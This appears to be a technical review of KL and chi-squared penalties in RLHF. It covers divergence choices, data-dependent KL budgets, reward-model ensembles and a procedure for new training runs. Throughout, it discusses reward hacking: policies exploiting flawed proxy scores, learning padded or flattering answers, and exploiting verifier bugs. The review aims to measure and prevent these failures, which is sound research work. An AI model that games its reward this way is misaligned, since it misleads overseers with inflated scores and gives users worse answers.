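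Real optimizers may not reach the target policy, and then the choice of divergence affects which policy they produce. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example with three actions, whose target probabilities are 5%, 70% and 25%. Suppose the model can represent only two policies, the first with probabilities of 75%, 15% and 10% and the second with 20%, 5% and 75%. Minimizing reverse KL selects the second policy, which is 0.97 nats from the target, compared with 1.71 for the first. Minimizing forward KL selects the first, because its divergence is 1.17 nats and the second's is 1.50.

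Go and colleagues used four divergences to train a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model to write positive text. The reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the text was positive, with β = 0.1, so the target distribution multiplied each text's original probability by the tenth power of the classifier's probability. Training with reverse KL, which is equivalent to ordinary RL with a KL penalty, produced the most positive text, but it also moved the model much farther from the original and made its text less varied. The other three divergences brought the model closer to the target by every measure except reverse KL, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

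In another task, the model had to include a given word. The rarest word, "Wikileaks", appeared in about 8 of every million samples from the original model, so a policy that always includes it has a KL of at least 11.7 nats from that model. Training with forward KL did worst here, even when forward KL was also the measure of success. Its training signal varied too much because a few samples that were far more likely under the target than under the policy dominated the updates.

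These differences come at least partly from the path the model takes during training. In a test designed so that the model could represent the target exactly, forward KL still lagged. Reverse KL lost variety at first but later recovered it. The ranking of the divergences stayed the same for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

Go and colleagues plot their results as alignment against variety. Reverse KL and forward KL are at opposite ends, and Jensen–Shannon lies on the frontier in every task shown. This makes Jensen–Shannon a reasonable choice for developers who want both alignment and variety. The results don't show that it reduces overoptimization, because the score that defined the target was also the measure of success. The higher score under reverse KL may reflect a larger KL from the original model.

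### Chi-squared preference optimization against DPO

Huang and colleagues tested χPO, their version of DPO with a combined chi-squared and KL penalty, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with three random seeds per setting and had GPT-4o compare the final summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
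| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO tolerated a weak penalty far better. Cutting β by a factor of ten cost it about 6 points after one pass and cost DPO about 41. This fits the limits on each penalty's ideal policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit at β = 0.005 is a roughly 200-fold increase in an answer's probability under the combined penalty, and too high to matter under KL.

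At their best settings, however, the two methods performed almost equally. χPO's lead of 0.7 points at β = 0.05 is well within the error. The table may also understate DPO's best performance, because it uses only final policies and DPO's win rate peaked about halfway through the first pass. Both methods got worse with long training, though some of the decline at four passes could be ordinary overfitting to repeated pairs.

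χPO also had a much lower KL than DPO at the same β. That is what we would expect, since its penalty is DPO's penalty plus a chi-squared term. DPO might have avoided most of the decline with a larger β or an earlier stop. Huang and colleagues recorded both win rate and KL during training but plotted them in separate charts. Plotting one against the other, with more values of β for DPO, would show whether χPO has a better curve. As it stands, the experiment supports χPO as a safer default.

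### Chi-squared and KL penalties in PPO

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in ordinary RLHF with a learned proxy. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy with PPO against a 70-million-parameter reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model as the gold judge. The table shows the median and standard deviation of the gold score over five seeds. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16.

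| Penalty coefficient | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 ± 0.68 | 8.80 ± 2.24 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 ± 0.10 | 16.25 ± 0.13 |

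Chi-squared improved on the starting policy at five of the nine coefficients, which span a factor of 100, while KL improved on it at only two neighboring ones. Chi-squared is therefore much safer for a developer who has to guess the coefficient. But both penalties did best one step away from a collapse, so developers using chi-squared still need to be careful near the peak.

The best chi-squared score was only 0.13 points higher than the best KL score. The difference was similar when GPT-4o-mini compared the best policies with the starting policy, with a median win rate of 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. Win rates varied more across seeds than between the two medians, ranging from 52.0% to 54.0% for chi-squared and from 11.9% to 53.8% for KL, where one run collapsed.

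This is an advantage in reliability, and it complicates the comparison of the peaks. To make KL runs as consistent as the best chi-squared runs, a developer would have to raise the KL coefficient to 0.08, where the median score is 16.52. Chi-squared then leads by 0.42, and its gain over the starting policy is almost four times KL's. However, the tested KL coefficients are about a factor of three apart, so a value between 0.025 and 0.08 might be both consistent and better than 16.52.

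The KL penalty in this experiment may also differ from the usual reverse KL. Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty term for each sampled answer to PPO's loss. For KL, the term was log u + 1/u − 1, which is the k3 estimator. Differentiating k3 on the policy's own samples pushes the policy to minimize forward KL, as Tang and Munos showed. The chi-squared term was u + 1/u − 2, and the same calculation gives the gradient of forward KL plus half the chi-squared divergence. If the code differentiated these terms directly, as the description suggests, the experiment compared forward KL with a mixture of forward KL and chi-squared, and did not test reverse KL.

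That would make the baseline easier to beat. In the small-budget formula from the previous section, forward KL has c = 1, which gives it lower quality than reverse KL whenever the highest-scoring answers are overrated. The mixture has c = ½, the same as reverse KL, so it would do no better than a standard KL penalty while the policy stays close to the reference. Farther away, the chi-squared part would restrain the policy more.

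The theory behind the penalty also did not predict the best coefficient. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the theoretical coefficient as the proxy score's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The best chi-squared coefficient in the RLHF experiment was about a thousandth of the standard deviation, which the formula would give only if the correlation were above 0.999999. However, the formula is for a penalty on the square root of chi-squared, and the RLHF code penalized chi-squared itself, so the formula did not directly apply to that experiment.

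The researchers found that enough optimization could exploit the gold model too, so they did not train a policy on the gold score for comparison.

The paper's four other environments don't involve language models, but they give clearer evidence about how high true quality peaks, because each penalty had its own sweep of coefficients and comparing the best results doesn't require a KL axis. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy mistakenly also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler. The best chi-squared policy scored 9.17 and the best KL policy 7.62, with small differences between seeds. (The paper's summary gives a lower figure for KL than its full results do.) KL had twice as many coefficients, so lack of tuning doesn't explain the gap, and the two penalties seem to produce different curves.

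The difference between chi-squared and KL was smaller in the more realistic simulations. Chi-squared was slightly better in traffic control and diabetes care, and KL was better in pandemic control, though by less than the spread across seeds. The choice of what to penalize often mattered more than the choice of divergence. In diabetes care, applying the KL penalty to the situations the policy encountered and the actions it took, rather than to its action probabilities, raised the score from −73,400 to −48,900. Then replacing KL with chi-squared raised it by only about 1,300 more.

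### Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon in recent work

Much recent work on other divergences concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example on a math problem. The score is then close to true quality, so the main worry is loss of variety. Researchers measure this with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have an average Pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's Pass@10 is 99.9%, while the second's is still 50%.

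Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on math and database queries. Pass@k fell both with reverse KL and with no KL penalty. These models could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. The team's method, which uses forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k over GRPO.

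The method changes more than the divergence. Before training, it samples answers from the starting model and sorts the prompts by how often the model succeeds. The penalty then applies only to prompts the model has nearly mastered, and the model trains on the harder ones without it. For a mastered prompt, minimizing forward KL amounts to fine-tuning on the starting model's correct answers. The improvement over GRPO could come from this fine-tuning, from removing the penalty on hard prompts, or from the choice of divergence. Coefficients are also hard to compare between papers, because Li and colleagues define Jensen–Shannon divergence as half the quantity that Wang and colleagues use, so the same coefficient gives half the penalty.

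Other papers disagree about which direction of KL is better, but they measure distance from different policies. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL did significantly better when the penalty pulled the model toward an adjusted version of its own current distribution. He et al. changed the direction of their second penalty, which keeps PPO near the policy that generated the samples. In three runs with Qwen2-7B, forward KL made training steadier but ended with less reward.

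That reward is a proxy score. A penalty that prevents overoptimization should also lower the proxy score late in training, so the result could even be evidence in favor of forward KL. Neither comparison changed the penalty toward the original reference. *DyJR* (2026) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to keep the model near its recent successful answers and omits the penalty toward the original reference.

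### The evidence in one table

| Study | Model | Divergences | Horizontal axis | Judge | KL matched? | People rated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, film reviews | GPT-2-large | Reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon, α | Divergence | Sentiment classifier | Not between penalties | No | f-DPO beats PPO |
| Wang and colleagues, dialogue | Pythia 2.8B | Same | None | Accuracy on preference pairs | No | No | Reverse KL most accurate, forward KL most varied |
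| Go and colleagues | Mainly GPT-2, up to 1.5B | Reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon, total variation, all to a fixed target | Training progress or variety | Classifiers and rules | No, but recorded | No | Jensen–Shannon balances score and variety |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia 1B | KL, chi-squared plus KL | Training progress | GPT-4o | No, but recorded | No | Similar best result, much smaller decline with chi-squared |
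| Laidlaw and colleagues, RLHF | Pythia 1.4B | KL, chi-squared | Penalty coefficient | Gold reward model, GPT-4o-mini | No | No | Slightly better best result and wider safe range with chi-squared |
| Li and colleagues | Llama and Qwen, 7B–32B | Reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon | Number of attempts | Answer checkers | No | No | More variety with forward KL and Jensen–Shannon |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | Reverse and forward KL to the sampling policy | Training progress | Proxy score | No | No | Forward KL steadier, with less reward |

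### A better curve or a safer default?

The evidence that changing the divergence can improve the curve comes from chi-squared. Theory predicts a higher peak when the top-scoring answers are overrated, the grid world shows one, and the RLHF results of Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest one. In related work, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a version of best-of-n with a different regularizer and proves that, with suitable tuning, its performance doesn't decline as n grows.

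For language models, though, the measured gains at the peak are small. χPO and DPO were statistically tied at their best settings. The RLHF lead of 0.13 is half the standard deviation of the KL runs, and the KL penalty used for comparison may have been the wrong one. The best-of-n result rules out a decline, but a developer can also avoid one in ordinary best-of-n by stopping at the best n, so an advantage over that would require a higher peak.

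The evidence that chi-squared is a safer default is much stronger, since it tolerated weaker penalties in both language-model experiments and longer training in the one that tested it. This advantage may be partly a matter of units, because the same range of β covers a smaller range of policies under chi-squared than under KL. A developer who measured KL and stopped at the right point might get the same quality from either penalty.

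That reply assumes the developer can find the right point, which requires a trustworthy judge and many checkpoints. A team with only a proxy score may notice the decline too late. For that team, a penalty that fails gradually is useful even if it doesn't raise peak quality. The advantage is smaller for a team that already evaluates its checkpoints carefully.

No public study appears to compare several divergences at matched KL with human raters. Confirming a difference of 0.7 points, like the one between χPO and DPO, would take about 40,000 human comparisons per policy, or about $12,000 per policy at the price Dubois and colleagues paid in 2023. A first test for a difference of 5 points would need only one of their $242 batches per policy.

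## Setting a KL budget for a new run

No formula gives the right KL budget for a new model in advance. Experiments show that the budget depends mostly on the reward model and its training data, and much less on the size of the policy. A developer can use these results to choose a starting range, then measure quality at several KL levels to find where it peaks.

### Reward model size, data and policy size

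In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues varied these one at a time. Larger proxies led to higher true quality, and the fit coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For PPO, a was nearly the same for every proxy, so the improvement came from a smaller b. Even a slightly smaller b helps a lot. In the invented PPO example from earlier, cutting b by 10% moves the peak from 55 nats to 106 and raises the peak true quality by a quarter.

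More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Beyond that threshold, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same true quality as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. The threshold was about the same for large and small proxies, although the researchers note that other results at OpenAI contradicted this.

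One hypothesis is that two proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Experimental results gave it only weak support. If it is right, a developer can compare proxies by validation loss without training any policies.

Policy size made little difference to the budget. The 6-billion-parameter policy started better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but true quality peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy score and true quality was nearly the same. A developer might therefore find the budget with a small policy and reuse it for a larger one. This is riskier with direct alignment methods, since the smallest Pythia model in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments began to decline much earlier than the largest.

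### How much KL a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the gain in true quality is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K) for M comparisons and a KL budget of K. Once K exceeds log M, raising the KL budget therefore adds little without more data.

They derive this from a simplified model of preference training. It has a large collection of possible answers whose true quality is normally distributed, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses among the suitable answers without regard to quality. The developer picks the pairs to compare without knowing how good the answers are. If we measure the gain in standard deviations of true quality, every policy satisfies

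gain ≤ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof limits the gain once through the KL and once through the data. For the KL limit, let R be an answer's true quality, in standard deviations above the reference average. A standard inequality says that the average of any function f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference. Take f = tR for some positive number t. R is normally distributed under the reference, so the average of e^(tR) is e^(t²/2), and the inequality becomes

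t × gain ≤ K + t²/2

Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + t/2. This bound holds for every t > 0 and is tightest at t = √(2K), where it gives gain ≤ √(2K).

For the data limit, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, the quality of the best compared answer that suits the prompt (or zero, if none is above average). At most 2pM compared answers suit a prompt on average. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most 1 + 2pM × e^(t²/2), which is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives

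t × gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²/2

This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the gain is at most √(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Neither argument depends on how the developer trains the proxy or on whether the labels are noisy.

Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting K near log(pM). A smaller budget forgoes some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The fraction p describes how widely preference data apply. If p is 1, every comparison is relevant to every prompt, while if p is 0.01, a comparison about a cake recipe might help with other baking questions but not with a Python error. The table shows the advised budget in nats and the largest gain it allows, in standard deviations.

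| Comparisons M | Budget, p = 1 | Largest gain, p = 1 | Budget, p = 0.01 | Largest gain, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 30,000 | 10.3 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 3,000,000 | 14.9 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 4.5 |

Each tenfold increase in data adds 2.3 nats to the budget. In this table, it raises the largest possible gain by 9% to 30%, and by less each time. Nobody can measure p directly, but a tenfold error in p also shifts the budget by only 2.3 nats.

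The table makes the advice look more exact than it is. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses a dataset that compares every pair in a group of about √(2M) answers. With this dataset, the gain stops growing at a KL of about log(p√(2M)). For p = 1, that is half the upper limit, so with 300,000 comparisons the useful budget could end anywhere from 6.7 to 13.3 nats.

The theorem also gives only the point where extra KL stops helping, not the point where it starts to do harm. The theorem's proxy is the best possible estimate of true quality given the data, so its average score is always right and optimizing it never lowers quality. Real proxies have systematic errors, so quality can peak at a KL well below log(pM).

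The formula is a guide for best-of-n and for policies close to the ideal KL-penalized one. PPO uses much of its KL on changes that don't affect the score, so a PPO run may need a much larger budget.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model based on Llama 3.3. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the gold model labeled them in 300 pairs per prompt. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. The team then applied best-of-n and the ideal KL-penalized solution to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy.

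They then fitted these peaks with four functions of M, each with a free intercept and slope. The table shows R², the share of variation each function explains, for the ideal KL-penalized policy. Best-of-n gave similar results.

| Proxy | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
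| 4B | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it hardly separates log M from √log M. Log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, while √log M fit better by a small but statistically significant margin for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The choice barely matters for planning, because going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add as much as the previous tenfold increase under log M and 91% as much under √log M.

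The good fit doesn't confirm the theory behind the law. Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain in this test, because none of the evaluated answers appeared in a comparison. Real reward models learn general features, such as whether code runs, and apply them to new answers. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so they don't test the advice about where to set K. The largest n gives a KL of 8.0 nats by the usual formula, well below the 12.6 nats recommended for 300,000 comparisons if p is 1.

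Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and a larger M always meant more prompts. A developer with one comparison for each of many prompts might see a different trend. The experiment used no human raters and trained no policies, and the researchers leave both to future work.

### Getting more from the proxy

Collecting ten times as many labels is expensive, so it makes sense to look for cheaper ways to make the proxy more reliable. The best-tested one is an ensemble. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes experiments with five reward models trained on the same data, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways. They took the average, took the lowest score, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the average:

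score = average − λ × variance of the five scores

With best-of-n, the KL depends only on n, so methods compared at the same n have equal KL. At n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, the ensembles raised the gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with exact labels and up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Some of the 75% gain comes from avoiding the single model's decline. That decline was hardly visible with exact labels, so the 30% gain is better evidence that ensembles reach a higher peak. With noisy labels, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented the decline, but plain averaging did not.

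Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of quality, while a single reward model needed β = 0.2 and lost a significant amount of quality. The cautious ensembles matched or beat the single model at every penalty strength, as we would expect from a higher curve, but this comparison used final policies, not policies at equal KL. The improvements remained with larger proxies or more data.

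An ensemble cannot remove errors that all its members share, such as a preference for length. With the variances from the earlier example of two reward models, averaging five models gives a true gain 7% larger than using one at equal KL. The increase would be 10% with infinitely many models, and 22% if the shared error were also removed. In another ensemble study, cited by Aouad and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

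Fresh labels on the policy's own answers should help with shared errors, because people can mark down the padded or flattering answers that the policy has learned to write. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies with new human feedback about once a week in 2022. How much fresh labels help at equal KL is much less certain, because Gao and colleagues did not test their formula for repeated rounds. Aouad and colleagues assume that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, so their theory does not cover this case.

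Larger reward models, more comparisons and cautious ensembles therefore have the strongest evidence of raising the curve. An ensemble is the easiest of the three to add to an existing project because it needs no new labels or larger base model, although scoring each answer takes five times as much compute.

### Which recipes still penalize KL

Most RLHF against a learned reward model still includes a KL penalty, but many developers drop it when the rewards are verifiable. Lambert explains that developers removed the penalty to let models explore further, because reasoning runs had grown much longer than RLHF runs and their rewards were less prone to overoptimization. His examples from 2025 include Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1.

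Reports on two other open models give similar reasons for removing the KL term. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes removing it to allow less restricted updates, and reports that this caused neither overoptimization nor unstable training. *GLM-5* (2026), on a Chinese open-weight model, describes removing it from the reasoning stage to speed up improvement. In that stage, judge models rather than simple programs decided whether some of the answers were right.

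*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. It also corrects the k3 estimator in GRPO's loss by multiplying it by the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. Ordinary k3 gives a biased gradient because it omits how the weights affect which tokens the policy samples. Differentiating the ratio includes this effect and removes the bias.

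KL can also be used late in training to pull the model toward a better teacher. This KL does not measure or limit the distance from the reference. GLM-5's final stage teaches the model to imitate its own checkpoints from earlier stages, to recover skills that later training weakened. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging more than ten specialist models into one by minimizing the reverse KL from the merged model to each specialist. The developers calculate this KL over the whole vocabulary at each position, because estimates from sampled tokens were noisy and often made training unstable.

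A KL penalty still seems useful when the reward is less trustworthy. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trains agents to operate apps and websites, where several actions may be right but the checker accepts only the one in a demonstration. Without a penalty, the agents' behavior quickly lost variety. A small penalty prevented this and made offline scores better at predicting success on live tasks. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), the reward was the model's own certainty. A penalty of β = 0.005 slowed the collapse into short, overconfident answers but did not stop it.

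*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains why a KL penalty can't make up for a faulty checker. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference, regardless of which answers are correct, so the rate of exploitation stays low only if both the KL and the reference's own exploitation rate are low. If the reference exploits a bug in 1% of its answers, a policy with a KL of 1 nat could exploit it in up to 36%, and one with a KL of 4.6 nats could exploit it every time. RLHF policies often exceed 4.6 nats, so the penalty would offer little protection against a bug that the reference already exploits occasionally.

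Recent practice does not contradict the evidence of overoptimization, because developers mostly drop the KL penalty where the proxy is close to true quality and high scores are rarely wrong. Even without a penalty, developers can measure a run's KL from its reference and limit it by stopping early.

### A procedure for a new run

The steps below combine the findings above with those of earlier sections. The specific numbers are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

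#### Pilot ratings

Before training, several people rate the same few hundred answers from the reference policy. Their ratings show how much they agree, whether proxy scores track their average rating, and whether an automated judge can replace them. The developer should check the judge separately on pairs in which the longer answer is worse, since a preference for length is the most common shared bias.

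If the proxy is barely better than chance, or there are only one or two thousand comparisons, collecting more labels will probably help more than training a policy. Pilot ratings can be used to forecast the very start of the curve of true quality against KL, but not its peak. Some comparisons should be set aside to train a held-out reward model.

#### Best-of-n and a sweep

Best-of-n gives a first curve of judged quality against KL without any training. Sampling 1,024 answers to each of 200 prompts covers KLs up to 5.9 nats. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports that generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy took about 700 GPU hours. At the same rate, 1,024 answers to each of 200 prompts would take about 11 GPU hours. If judged quality already declines within this range, the proxy needs to be improved before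 any policy is worth training.

The proxy score at this peak is a better first guess for PPO's limit than the KL distance there, which should not be used as PPO's budget. The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score than by KL.

The next step is a sweep of the training method. It is sensible to start with values of β about a factor of three apart, then search more finely near the best one. The finer search matters because both penalties in Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment did best at a setting next to one that collapsed. As in a comparison of methods, at least one run must go past the peak in quality, and each setting needs several seeds. DPO runs need frequent checkpoints in the first quarter of the data, where quality often peaks. For PPO without a penalty, checkpoints at equal intervals of training steps are also roughly equally spaced in d.

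#### Held-out judging

The developer picks checkpoints at about six KL levels, equally spaced in d. For PPO these might be 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 nats, and the developer adds higher levels if quality is still rising. An automated judge that had no part in training scores every checkpoint on new prompts. People then need to compare only a few, such as the starting policy, the apparent best checkpoint and the ones on either side of it.

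Near the peak, developers should compare checkpoints directly with each other rather than with a shared baseline. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points in win rates against a baseline, at two standard errors, takes about 2,200 comparisons per checkpoint, or 4,400 for two. If the win rates are near 50%, comparing the two checkpoints head to head takes only about 1,100, which would cost about $330 at the price Dubois and colleagues paid in 2023.

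#### A stopping rule

The developer should fix the stopping rule before the main run, so that nobody extends the run just because the proxy score is still rising. One workable rule is to stop when the held-out judge scores two checkpoints in a row clearly below the best so far. The developer then keeps the lowest-KL checkpoint whose quality is within one standard error of the best.

This rule favors smaller budgets because overshooting the peak usually loses more of the gain than stopping short of it. In the PPO example, stopping at half the KL of the peak keeps 95% of the gain, and stopping at a quarter keeps 85%. Going to four times the KL of the peak keeps only 61%.

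If quality is still rising when the run reaches its planned KL, resetting the reference may work better than gradually weakening the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested a weakening penalty by using β/i in round i with the original reference, and it did not match their reset method. Resets worked better with more training steps between them, but cost limited the team to 200 in most experiments.

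#### What to publish

A chart of quality against KL is useful to other developers only if they can tell how its authors measured both axes. The accompanying text or data should include:

- the KL estimator, its direction, and whether the axis shows KL or its square root
- the original reference policy, the sampling settings, and the average answer length at each point
- every setting, seed and checkpoint, including the runs that collapsed
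- the proxy score and true quality at each point, with standard errors
- who or what judged quality, and whether the same judge labeled the training data
- the number of comparisons and prompts behind the proxy, its size, and its validation accuracy
- the stopping rule, and whether the developer chose it before seeing the results
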